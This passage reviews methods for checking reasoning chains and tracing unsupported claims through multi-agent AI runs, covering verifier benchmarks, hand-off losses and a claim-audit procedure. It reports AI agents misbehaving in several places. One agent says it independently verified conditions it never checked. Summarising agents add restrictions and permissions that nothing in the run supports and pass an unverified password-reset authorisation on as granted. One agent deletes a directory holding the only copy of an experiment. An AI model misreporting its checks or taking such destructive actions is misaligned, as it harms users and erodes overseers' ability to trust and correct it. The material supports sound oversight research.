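ARES takes less computation than the formula implies, because it doesn't run the entailment model twice on the same input. In the team's tests, it needed between 3% and 31% of the samples the formula gives. Raising ε to 0.4, which takes 17 runs for ten claims, made little difference on artificial data and lowered scores by a few points on one set of maths solutions.

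### Where ARES helps

You and colleagues measured how well ARES separates sound steps from unsound ones. For unsound steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that really are unsound, and recall is the share of unsound steps that the checker flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The team calculated F1 for sound and unsound steps separately and averaged them. If half the steps are sound, a checker that passes every step gets 67% on the sound steps and 0% on the unsound ones, for an average of 33%.

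The best results came from ClaimTrees, a set of artificial puzzles. The given claims are rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG", and the chain applies one after another. The researchers remove one rule, so the step that uses it has no support, and every step after that is a propagated error. ARES reached an F1 of 90.3% with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, compared with 62.8% for judging the whole chain and 49.1% for checking each step against everything before it. A separate test varied the length of the chain:

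| Steps in the chain | ARES | Whole chain | Against everything before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 67.3% |
| 10 | 93.6% | 75.0% | 53.8% |
| 20 | 97.8% | 58.6% | 44.0% |
| 30 | 97.1% | 48.2% | 38.7% |
| 50 | 89.0% | 38.5% | 34.0% |

In chains of 50 steps, checking each step against everything before it is hardly better than accepting every step, because errors carry into later steps. When the researchers inserted false rules that no later step used, both simpler designs did about as well as ARES.

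The advantage mostly disappears on more natural data. PRMBench contains maths solutions, some with altered steps, and DeltaBench contains long chains from reasoning models.

| Data and entailment model | ARES | Whole chain | Against everything before |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | 64.0% | 64.3% | 59.6% |
| PRMBench, Qwen3-4B | 63.6% | 67.5% | 64.1% |
| DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | 70.8% | 38.1% | 69.9% |
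| DeltaBench, Qwen3-4B | 49.8% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

You et al. describe ARES as the best method on both PRMBench and DeltaBench with GPT-4o-mini, but the whole-chain judge did slightly better on PRMBench. On DeltaBench, judging step by step helped GPT-4o-mini a great deal, while sampling added about one point, which is within the margin of error. Their explanation is that errors propagate less in these chains and that the labels don't always count a propagated error as an error. If so, these datasets can't show much benefit from catching propagated errors. PERL labels such errors explicitly and would be a better test, but they didn't use it.

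ARES can also use a process reward model as its entailment model. With one from Alibaba's Qwen team, ARES scored 73.3% on ten-step ClaimTrees, compared with 59.4% for the reward model alone. On PRMBench, the reward model alone did slightly better, scoring 74.9% compared with 73.6% for ARES.

In another test, the researchers used each method to choose between a correct solution and an altered copy. Using only the final step's score, ARES was right 66% of the time, compared with 24% for checking each step against everything before it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the 24% presumably reflects ties in which the final step passed in both versions. But when the researchers averaged the scores of all the steps, checking against everything before did better, 79% to 73%.

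### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only sampling error, the difference between the scores and what the entailment model would give over infinitely many runs. The model itself can be wrong. In these experiments it was usually a language model choosing from seven labels, which the program converted into numbers ranging from 1 for "very likely" through 0.8 for "likely" and 0.5 for "neutral" down to 0. A model trained on many contracts might rate a 2% late fee "likely". Steps 3, 4 and 5 would then all score about 0.8, and extra runs would only make that figure more precise. Even "neutral", a natural label for a claim that the premises don't bear on, would give step 3 a score of 0.5.

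ARES also needs someone to divide the text into claims first, and it can't show which part of a claim is wrong. It should give the one-line version of the invoice chain a low score, but it wouldn't score the 2% fee separately.

A strict entailment model rejects any step that needs background knowledge, even true knowledge such as the number of days in March, unless the given claims include it. *VeriCoT* looks for such premises itself. The instructions for labelling PERL treat general mathematical principles as part of the question, so nobody has to list the rules of arithmetic. ARES lets the user add background facts to the given claims, but the result then depends on which facts they add. For example, listing "such contracts carry a 2% late fee" as given would raise steps 3, 4 and 5 to a score of 1.

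Assigning probabilities to the given claims partly solves this problem. A user who is only 90% sure of the invoice date can enter it with a probability of 0.9. Step 1 then scores about 0.9, and step 4, which needs both the date and the fee, falls from 0.1 to 0.09. The user still has to get the 90% estimate from outside the chain.

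## How well do people and models find the faulty step?

Every checker described so far depends on something, usually a language model, that can recognise a bad step. How well it does so depends heavily on the kind of fault. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave people and models the same chains of thought about moral questions and asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

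Each of 800 people recruited online saw one picture, a short description of a situation, a chain of thought and its verdict ("morally wrong" or "not morally wrong"). They were asked whether the reasoning had a factual or logical error and answered yes or no, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system. The researchers left some chains unaltered. In the rest, they deleted a step that the verdict depended on (an omission), negated an earlier claim (a contradiction) or added a detail that neither the picture nor the text supported (a hallucination).

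| Chain | People who reported an error | Six models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Hallucination | 66% | 50–88% |

About 16% of people also reported an error in the unaltered chains. Nobody had to point to the faulty step, so some of those counted as detecting an error may have objected to something else.

Deleting a step turns it into an unstated premise. Every remaining sentence may be true, so readers have nothing specific to object to. Park and colleagues suggest that some readers thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. If so, some of the 61% who saw no error were arguably right, because leaving out an obvious premise isn't a factual or logical error. But as with the campaign slogans, readers may not challenge a claim they supply themselves, such as the fee in the one-line invoice chain.

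### Tone and agreement

Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "without doubt", made people less likely to report an error: 40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. The reporting rates are too low to cover only the altered chains, so they must include the unaltered ones too. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms.

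People also reported more errors when the verdict disagreed with the dataset's label. The rate rose from 4% to 27% for unaltered chains and from 31% to 48% for omissions, with similar rises for the other two kinds. A reader who is sure that a conclusion is wrong has grounds to suspect the argument, but this also means that people scrutinize a chain less when they welcome its conclusion. People who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.1 out of 7, about the same as people who had read an unaltered chain (3.2). Those who noticed an error rated it at 2.0.

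### Asking a model again, or asking it differently

Park and colleagues also repeated the model check five times on 50 chains of each kind. It caught the contradictions in every call. It caught omissions in 28.4% of calls, and only 42% of them even once. If every omission had had the same 28.4% chance of being caught each time, five calls would have caught most of them at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.284)^5 ≈ 81%

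So the check tends to miss the same omissions every time, and repeating the question is a poor remedy.

Changing the judge model's prompt works better. The judge caught 31% of omissions when the prompt asked only whether there was an error, and 79% when it defined the three kinds of error, while false alarms stayed at 20%. Telling the judge to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50%. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) also attributes much of the weakness of smaller models to prompts. Combining several prompts let Qwen3.5-35B judge proofs about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

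### Checking olympiad mathematics

Mathematicians can usually tell whether a step in a proof is justified, but checking takes them a long time. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent olympiad-level problems and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Expert annotators then spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, with three rounds of review.

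The marking was strict, counting a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake or relied on a result that the solution hadn't adequately justified. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were right throughout.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on these solutions. The table gives combined scores for judging every step and for finding the first error in a solution. These scores again balance accuracy on right and wrong items.

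| Verifier | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

The weak verifiers fail because they mark almost every step correct. Judging from its scores, GPT-4.1 passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only 14% of the wrong ones. A pass from such a verifier means very little, since about 39% of the steps GPT-4.1 passed were wrong, compared with 42% of all steps.

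Many of the errors that verifiers accepted were claims without enough support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open verifier, accepted the step without mentioning the missing justification.

Letting a verifier reason for longer helped, as gpt-oss-120B scored 74.6 at high effort and 61.5 at low effort. Taking a majority vote over many quick runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

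Voting probably fails because separate readings seldom flag exactly the same step, as Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reasoning Jury*. In their tests on the same solutions, majority votes caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps. Having three copies of gpt-oss-120B read a solution separately and then argue about what they had found worked better, scoring 82.3, about 13 points more than the best single reading. Keeping every flag that any reader raised gave most of the benefit. But pooling can't help with an error that every reading misses, which seems to be the usual problem with omissions.

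Newer models aren't always better at finding the faulty step. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 in the *Reasoning Jury* tests, about the same as GPT-5 a year earlier. With a longer prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. It flagged steps correctly 82% of the time, but it missed more than a third of all the faulty steps.

### Why older benchmarks look nearly solved

ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which people marked the first error, used to be a hard test. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared it with its own newer set, OPV-Bench, and scored verifiers in three ways. The strictest required the exact step, the next allowed an answer one step off, and the most lenient required only a correct judgement of whether the solution had an error anywhere. These are the F1 scores of gpt-oss-120B when it didn't have the reference answers.

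| What counts as right | ProcessBench | OPV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| The exact step | 80.3 | 64.1 |
| Within one step | 86.6 | 69.3 |
| An error somewhere | 94.2 | 75.4 |

Most of the reasoning models in the comparison score above 90 on ProcessBench when they only have to detect whether a solution contains an error. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the age of the solutions, which came from non-thinking models and contain fairly elementary mistakes. Newer models make subtler ones. Selection probably widens the gap too, because the team mostly sent its annotators solutions on which its own verifier gave inconsistent verdicts.

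The verifier OPV reads a summary of the chain. The summary leaves out abandoned attempts and repeated calculations, which makes checking easier, but OPV can't catch a false claim in an abandoned attempt.

The newest ProcessBench result is close to the maximum score. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (November 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found the exact faulty step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions, came within one step in 94, and correctly accepted 97 of 100 flawless ones.

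*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested verifiers on 888 harder proofs, at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-4.1 was similarly lenient on easier material. When verifiers also had to locate and explain the error correctly, the best combined score fell from 76.0 to 65.1. Here too the researchers favoured proofs on which a verifier had given conflicting verdicts, so typical proofs should be easier to judge.

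Kong and colleagues also question whether checkers should look for the first error. A proof may contain a slip in notation at step 2 and a fatal gap at step 9, and a checker that stops at step 2 misses the more important fault. Their experts therefore marked the whole proof and separated errors that invalidate the argument from those a small correction would fix.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

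Even a fatal error may not look wrong at the step that introduces it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, by Wang and colleagues, distinguishes an error's origin from its exposure, the point where something visibly fails. For an added claim, the origin is the step where the claim enters the chain.

In their main example, a ten-year-old boy has recently developed diabetes, and the question is what is damaging the cells that make his insulin. Step 2 of the chain commits to a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe the genes and immune cells involved in type 1 diabetes. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is absurd, because beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug that increases urine. A checker that only looked backwards blamed step 5. Their method, called PRO, identified step 2. (Step 5 would still need its own correction.)

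PRO runs the usual test of each step against the question and earlier steps, then also tests whether the step can support the next one. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, either step could be at fault, so PRO divides both into smaller pieces and tests again. If the conflict remains, a language model proposes up to five possible origins, and the rewriting described earlier helps it choose among them.

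Wang and colleagues prove that the first alarm never comes later with both tests than with the incoming test alone. This holds only because the second test adds another way to raise an alarm, and the extra alarm may be false.

The gap between the step where an unsupported claim enters and the step where the problem shows also depends on how strictly the checker tests each new step. A checker that required entailment would reject every added claim where it first appears, so it would reject the 2% late fee at step 3 without looking ahead. A checker that accepts anything plausible would pass step 3 and might notice a problem only if a later step quoted a contract with no such fee. Strict entailment rejects nearly every ordinary chain, as the *VeriCoT* results showed, so practical checkers are lenient and the gap occurs in practice.

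PRO's gains are largest where an error can spread to many later steps. Wang and colleagues compared PRO with GoV, which checks blocks of steps against what came before. On school-level maths, the two methods' combined scores were within about a point of each other. On medical chains with planted errors, PRO was ahead by 2 to 20 points, depending on the model. On an arithmetic puzzle of adjustable size, PRO was a point behind at the smallest size and 10 points ahead at the largest.

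PRO achieved its medical scores partly by flagging errors more readily. It accepted fewer flawless chains than GoV with all four models, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it rejected slightly more than half of them. Looking ahead also isn't enough by itself. Removing the final stage, which chooses among possible origins of the error, lowered the school maths score from 79 to 58, below the 69 for a version with none of PRO's three additions.

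### Diagnosing errors on a screen

To trace an error back by hand, a person has to remember which steps depend on which, and a long chain can have more than a hundred steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that draws these connections as a diagram. It marks suspected errors in red, along with the steps that depend on them. Clicking a suspected factual error shows the evidence from a web search.

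One user examined a chain from DeepSeek-R1 about the 1977 New York Yankees. The model first gave a key statistic with the words "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figure without the hedge, although the model had found no new evidence, and the answer relied on the figure. Someone who read only the later steps would mistake a guess for an established fact.

Sixteen people tried the tool on two chains and gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. They were less happy with how clearly it showed errors spreading (5.44), and some found the diagram unreadable where many lines crossed. But nobody did the same tasks with plain text for comparison, and the study didn't measure speed or accuracy, so the ratings only show that people liked the tool.

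On 13 chains that people had labelled sentence by sentence, the automatic detector behind the diagram found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues trace 44% of the detector's false alarms to propagation, where it misjudges an early step and then flags the steps that depend on it. They accept the false alarms because users can check flagged steps faster than they can search a whole chain for an error the detector missed.

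### False alarms when faults are rare

Whether that is a good bargain depends on how common faults are. Suppose a share q of chains is faulty, and a checker catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The share of its flags that are right is then

q × r / (q × r + (1 − q) × f)

Claude Opus 5.5's results on ProcessBench suggest an r of 94%, if a miss by one step counts as a catch, and an f of 3%. Half the solutions in that test were faulty. In ordinary use faults may be much rarer. For instance, Wu and colleagues estimated that about 7% of the solutions in a popular training set had flawed reasoning despite a correct answer. For 1,000 chains, the same checker would give these results:

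| Faulty chains | Faults caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 470 | 15 | 97% |
| 70 | 66 | 28 | 70% |
| 10 | 9 | 30 | 24% |

The checker is equally good in every row. In the last row, a reviewer has to look at about four flagged chains to find one real fault. That is worth doing if missing a fault would be worse than having to do four reviews.

Checking every step makes false alarms more common. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of good steps, independently, it will flag at least one step in 63% of flawless 100-step chains. Requiring unanimity has a similar effect. Kong and colleagues use a verifier that accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate readings. This catches errors that a single reading would miss, but if each reading wrongly rejected 5% of valid proofs, again independently, the verifier would reject 34% of valid proofs.

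Missing premises are even harder to find. With the general question, the judge in the moral-reasoning study caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of unaltered chains. If 100 chains in 1,000 lacked a needed premise, it would catch 31 of them and wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. About 15% of the flagged chains would lack a needed premise, compared with 10% of all chains.

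## How can an overseer trace an added claim through a long agent run?

A chain of thought is a single text that a checker can read in full. An agent's run also includes web searches, calls to other programs and messages between models, and it can last for hundreds of steps. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, many agents periodically summarize the record, drop most of it and continue from the summary. An early claim may therefore go through several rewrites, by models that lack access to its source, before it reaches the final answer.

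*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a system that monitors industrial equipment. A user asks whether there were anomalies in the water flow of a cooling unit during one week. One agent downloads the sensor data, and another runs an anomaly-detection program, which returns nothing. A third agent, which summarises the results, then answers that there were anomalies. The user sees only this answer, but an overseer with the full record can find the empty result.

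### How a guess loses its label

*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) gives an example in which a planning agent asserts that somebody has authorised a reset of the chief executive's password. A good hand-off adds that "this has not been verified", while a bad one tells the next agent to reset the password "as per authorization". The paper examines 60 summaries and 250 memory notes. Summarising agents lost the unverified status in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and systems that compress information into a memory lost it in 36% to 90% of notes, depending on the system.

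*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes the same problem in products that extract facts from conversations and store them. These products can turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated statement that an agent relies on in later steps. This can happen without an attacker, for example when a remark that was true goes out of date and the correction never reaches the store, so the old remark stays there as a fact.

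Agents also invent rules in their summaries. In tests for *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), AI readers found that 1.2% to 2.4% of agents' own summaries contained restrictions that nothing in the run supported, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained unsupported permissions. The readers saw only summaries that a simple filter had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. If each summary independently had a 2% chance of adding an invented restriction, a run with 20 summaries would have about a one-in-three chance of acquiring at least one.

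Better hand-offs can prevent some of this. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) attributes most of the information lost at hand-offs to summarizing earlier summaries. The loss disappeared when models wrote each summary from the original record. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a different method, which checks each summary entry against the run's history and deletes unsupported entries before the next hand-off.

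Another approach is to attach a claim's provenance, meaning its origin and history, to the claim itself. The system in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) passes on each claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history. Agents that used it made fewer unsupported additions than agents that exchanged plain text. The system doesn't verify anything, so a false claim can still be passed on with complete labels. *LMLineage* (2026) automatically traces each part of an agent's output to the inputs it came from, and reserves a share of the attribution for the model's own knowledge. A late fee that came from the model's training would belong in that share.

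### Errors planted in a pipeline

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how much harder an error is to detect after each hand-off. They built a pipeline of four agents that answers questions about company accounts. A researcher extracts figures from official filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the analysis into prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text.

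Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the researcher's output, mostly by changing an amount by 15% to 40%. In their example of how such errors develop, the researcher gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, and the analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise. The writer then adds another unsupported claim by blaming supply chains for the rise.

Two detectors checked for each error at every stage. GPT-4o flagged suspicious claims in the text without access to any sources, and a simple program compared the figures with reference values.

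| Output checked | GPT-4o | Program | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

At least one detector caught 244 of the errors (70.5%) at every stage. The detectors caught another 37 in the researcher's output but never again, and 31 in the researcher's and analyst's outputs but not afterwards.

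Singh and Pawar write that every error was detectable at the first stage, but their tables contradict this. One table lists 7 errors that both detectors missed at that stage and caught later, while the first-stage detection rate of 97.7% implies 8. The listed cases add up to only 344, two short of the total, so the eighth error may be one of the missing two. Their results support the weaker claim that every error was detected at one or more of the four stages.

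An error that the detectors miss may still disappear before the final report. Both detectors missed 82 errors in the reviewer's output, but some of those figures may no longer have been in the text. In a separate experiment that used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the agents and had no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors remained in the final report.

Checking and correcting the text after each agent reduced that figure to 16.2%, while a single check at the end left it at 58.4%. The check on the researcher's output caught 75.4% of the errors, nearly as many as the 76.9% caught by all the checks together. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than the method. However, the check at the end could only report errors, with no later agent to correct them, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of checking early. The checks also used reference values, which an overseer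 of real work seldom has.

### Splitting a research run into claims

In a real run, nobody knows in advance which claims are false. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, a study from January that they have since revised, looked at deep research agents, which plan and run repeated web searches and then write a report. They sort hallucinations into four types:

- Grounding hallucinations are claims that the sources don't support. The agent has fabricated a claim if nothing it retrieved supports it, and misattributed a claim if the support is in a different document from the one it cites.
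- Noise-induced hallucinations occur when the agent retrieves relevant evidence but doesn't use it.
- Intent hallucinations are plans that stray from the user's request or ignore one of its conditions.
- Propagation hallucinations are later actions that build on earlier hallucinated content.

The method splits each run into individual claims and planned actions, and the user's question into separate conditions. It checks a claim in the report against the documents the report cites, then against everything else the agent retrieved. A claim from an intermediate step can also pass if it follows from earlier supported claims.

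The table gives percentages, except for unused evidence, which is a score from 0 to 100. Grok's website didn't show its plans, so Grok has no results in the last two columns.

| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Unused evidence | Conditions ignored | Actions built on hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 27.6 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 31.5 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
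| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 39.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 23.5 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 48.1 | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 9.9 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

Between 22% and 32% of claims were fabricated or misattributed. Ordinary questions would probably give lower rates, because the team chose 75 of its 100 questions for causing many hallucinations in two other agents. It altered the other 25 to have no answer. The Qwen and Salesforce agents handled most of these unanswerable questions correctly, but they correctly answered none of the 25 answerable questions that had short, definite answers. An agent that often declines to answer can look careful even if it can't tell which questions have answers.

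The table's propagation column counts only planned actions, which may be why propagation seems rare there. Zhan and colleagues also linked two false claims when the earlier one entailed the later one. In the Gemini and OpenAI runs, they found that over 57% of the errors linked to later ones came in the first third of the run. A claim that only restates an earlier one would also be linked to it, so a link doesn't prove that the first claim caused the second.

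The instructions for splitting text into claims also discard speculative sentences, including those with "may", "likely" or "seems". Suppose an agent writes that a late fee is likely 2%, and later that it is 2%. The method would check only the later sentence, so the claim would seem to have entered the run later than it did.

### Following a claim back to its support

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, track tentative claims but count them as errors only once the agent commits to them. They collected 2,790 runs by giving 465 tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two agent frameworks. They divided every run into spans, or stretches of work with one local goal. Experts, helped by suggestions from language models, then marked the spans that introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement affecting the answer.

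Such a span appeared in 97.3% of failed runs, but also in 36.9% of successful ones. Only 2.9% of search spans contained an error, compared with 60.5% of the spans in which the agent chose between candidates or settled on an answer.

In one run, the agent had to identify an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in two years. A helper agent reported that Alexis Peri matched, but the record contains no searches by the helper, and some of the talks weren't clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report and then wrote, including in its final answer, as if it had independently verified every condition. The essay title was right, and many of the models that later checked the run found no error in it.

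From the 2,790 runs, the team selected 1,000 for a test called TELBench, in which a model has to pick out the error spans. Its own tool for the task, DRIFT, works as follows:

1. A model lists the claims that matter to the answer. For each, it records the span that introduces the claim, the first span that relies on it and the later spans that reuse it.
2. Another call looks for support within the run and rates it as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
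3. Specialised checks examine the doubtful claims, for example for a confused name or a wrong calculation.
4. A final step follows each doubtful claim forward and marks the spans that commit to it, reuse it or put it in the answer.

The table compares DRIFT with a model that reads the whole run once. F1 combines precision and recall, and "first error" is the percentage of runs in which the model identified the earliest error span.

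| Model | F1, one reading | F1, DRIFT | First error, one reading | First error, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7 | 19.9 |

DRIFT is much better at showing that a run relies on a bad claim than at showing where the claim entered. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points, but the gains that large are all in F1. The largest gain in finding the first error is 13 points, and on the harder runs no model found that error more than 12% of the time.

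### Does locating the first mistake make agents more reliable?

Coding agents pose the same problem over longer runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (September 2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues released TRAVERSE, a set of 1,423 runs in which people marked the first mistake. They counted a decision as a mistake if it was wrong given the evidence available at the time and led away from any solution. An unsupported guess that happens to be right doesn't count, so TRAVERSE covers fewer cases than an audit of added claims would.

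Of six large models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on failed software repairs, finding the exact step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on failed terminal tasks, finding it in 32.3%. All six are older than the best models of late 2026. On the repairs, GPT-5.5 picked the exact step 22% of the time but came within three steps 49% of the time, so an overseer should also read the steps around the one the model picks. The end of a run is a poor place to look, because the last step was correct in itself in 84% of failed runs. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point.

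The team then trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on the labelled runs. It located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. To test whether Scout could make agents more reliable, Rahman and colleagues had it choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, the success rate went up by 8.4 percentage points, to 90.2%. The software repairs improved less (75.6% before, 78.0% after), and so did biological data analysis (50.1% before, 53.2% after).

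Reliability improved, but Scout chose each attempt by estimating whether the whole run was correct, and nobody used a located mistake to repair a run. The results suggest that training on labelled mistakes helps a model judge complete runs, but they don't show how much an agent would gain from learning where it went wrong. Some of the gains are also small. The gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to seven or eight of its 89 tasks, and on the software repairs another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 76.8% without Scout.

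### An audit procedure

An overseer can combine these methods into an audit that follows claims through a run. Researchers have tested most of its parts separately, but nobody seems to have tested the whole audit.

1. **Split the run into single claims.** Work from the stored record, not from the agent's summaries. Keep the original wording, including any hedges, and note where each claim first appears.
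2. **Record a source or premises for each claim.** A source might be a passage in a document, a tool's output or the user's message. Premises are the earlier claims that it follows from.
3. **List the claims that have neither.** Mark any that later became more certain without new evidence.
4. **Rank them by how many final conclusions depend on them,** directly or through other claims.
5. **Check the top ones against evidence from outside the run.** Asking the same agent whether it is sure doesn't count.
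6. **Correct any claim that fails, and rerun whatever depended on it.** Everything else can stay.

The count in step 4 is only a rough guide. One conclusion about a patient's dose may matter more than ten about the layout of a report, and it makes sense to check a doubtful claim before a near-certain one.

### A constructed illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A company sent out 120 invoices of €5,000 each last year and asks a team of agents what its customers owe in late fees. The agents' report has four conclusions:

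1. Customers paid 30 invoices late.
2. They owe €3,000 in fees (30 × €100).
3. The three slowest payers owe €1,200 of that, for 12 invoices.
4. After €600 in collection costs, pursuing the fees would bring in €2,400.

The overseer splits the run into 60 claims. Of these, 40 have a source and 15 follow from other claims, which leaves five with neither:

| Added claim | Conclusions that depend on it | Result of outside check |
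|---|---|---|
| Every customer has 30 days to pay | 1, 2, 3, 4 | True, according to the contracts |
| The late fee is 2% | 2, 3, 4 | False: the contracts set 1% |
| The company hasn't charged these fees yet | 2, 3, 4 | True, according to the accounts |
| Collecting each fee costs €20 | 4 | Not checked |
| Most of the late payers are retailers | None | Not checked |

The record shows how the false claim became established. The first agent wrote "probably 2%, contract not checked", the next summary shortened this to "late fee 2%", and the report presented it as a term of the contracts.

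At 1%, the fee is €50 per invoice. The overseer reruns conclusions 2, 3 and 4, which become €1,500, €600 and €900. Conclusion 1 doesn't depend on the fee, so it stands.

The correction also makes the unchecked estimate that collection costs €20 per invoice more important. Collection is worthwhile only if it costs less than the fee, so correcting the fee from €100 to €50 leaves much less room for error in that estimate. If collection really costs €60 per invoice, the company would lose €300 by pursuing the fees. The overseer should therefore rank the remaining claims again after each correction.

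### Costs and failure points

Checking every claim by hand is slow. Zhan and colleagues had two people check 20 research runs, each with about 440 claims and actions. A single pass through all 20 took 25 to 50 hours of work, or 1.25 to 2.5 hours per run. Reviewers of the much shorter industrial runs needed 8 to 12 minutes per run.

A language model can make the first pass with little compute. DRIFT used about 17,700 tokens per run with GPT-5.4, roughly three times as many as a single reading. But models miss some of the faults that matter most in an audit. The judge that Badave and colleagues tested caught 78 of the 95 cases in which people found a skipped or invented procedure, but only 3 of the 17 in which an agent referred to something that appeared nowhere earlier in the run.

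Wrong premise links can cause errors in both the ranking and the rerun. If the overseer's records don't connect conclusion 3 to the late fee, the corrected report will still contain the claim that three customers owe €1,200, out of a total that is now €1,500. A superfluous link only causes an unnecessary rerun. On maths problems, the best premise-finders listed about 97% of the real premises. At that rate, a conclusion ten links away from an added claim could be traced back to it only about 74% of the time, and links in a messy agent run are probably harder to find.

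Even when a claim has a citation, the source may not support it. In the deep research study, 7% to 21% of all claims were misattributed, which would be 4 to 13 claims in a run with 60. An overseer who accepted every citation at face value would list none of them in step 3. It is therefore worth opening the sources for the claims that the main conclusions depend on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, describes reliable tracing of single claims through long runs as an unsolved problem, because agents paraphrase, combine and compress evidence before they use it.

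The audit also covers only what the agents wrote down. If the 2% had come from a remark by the user that no agent mentioned, the overseer could still tell that the claim was unsupported but might not learn why it was there. Evidence that an agent retrieved and ignored won't appear on a list of claims either, so someone has to search the retrieved documents for anything that contradicts the main conclusions.

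Finally, a rerun can replace a calculation but can't undo an action. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The automatic test scored the task as solved. An overseer has to check an assumption like "nobody needs these files" before the agent acts on it.
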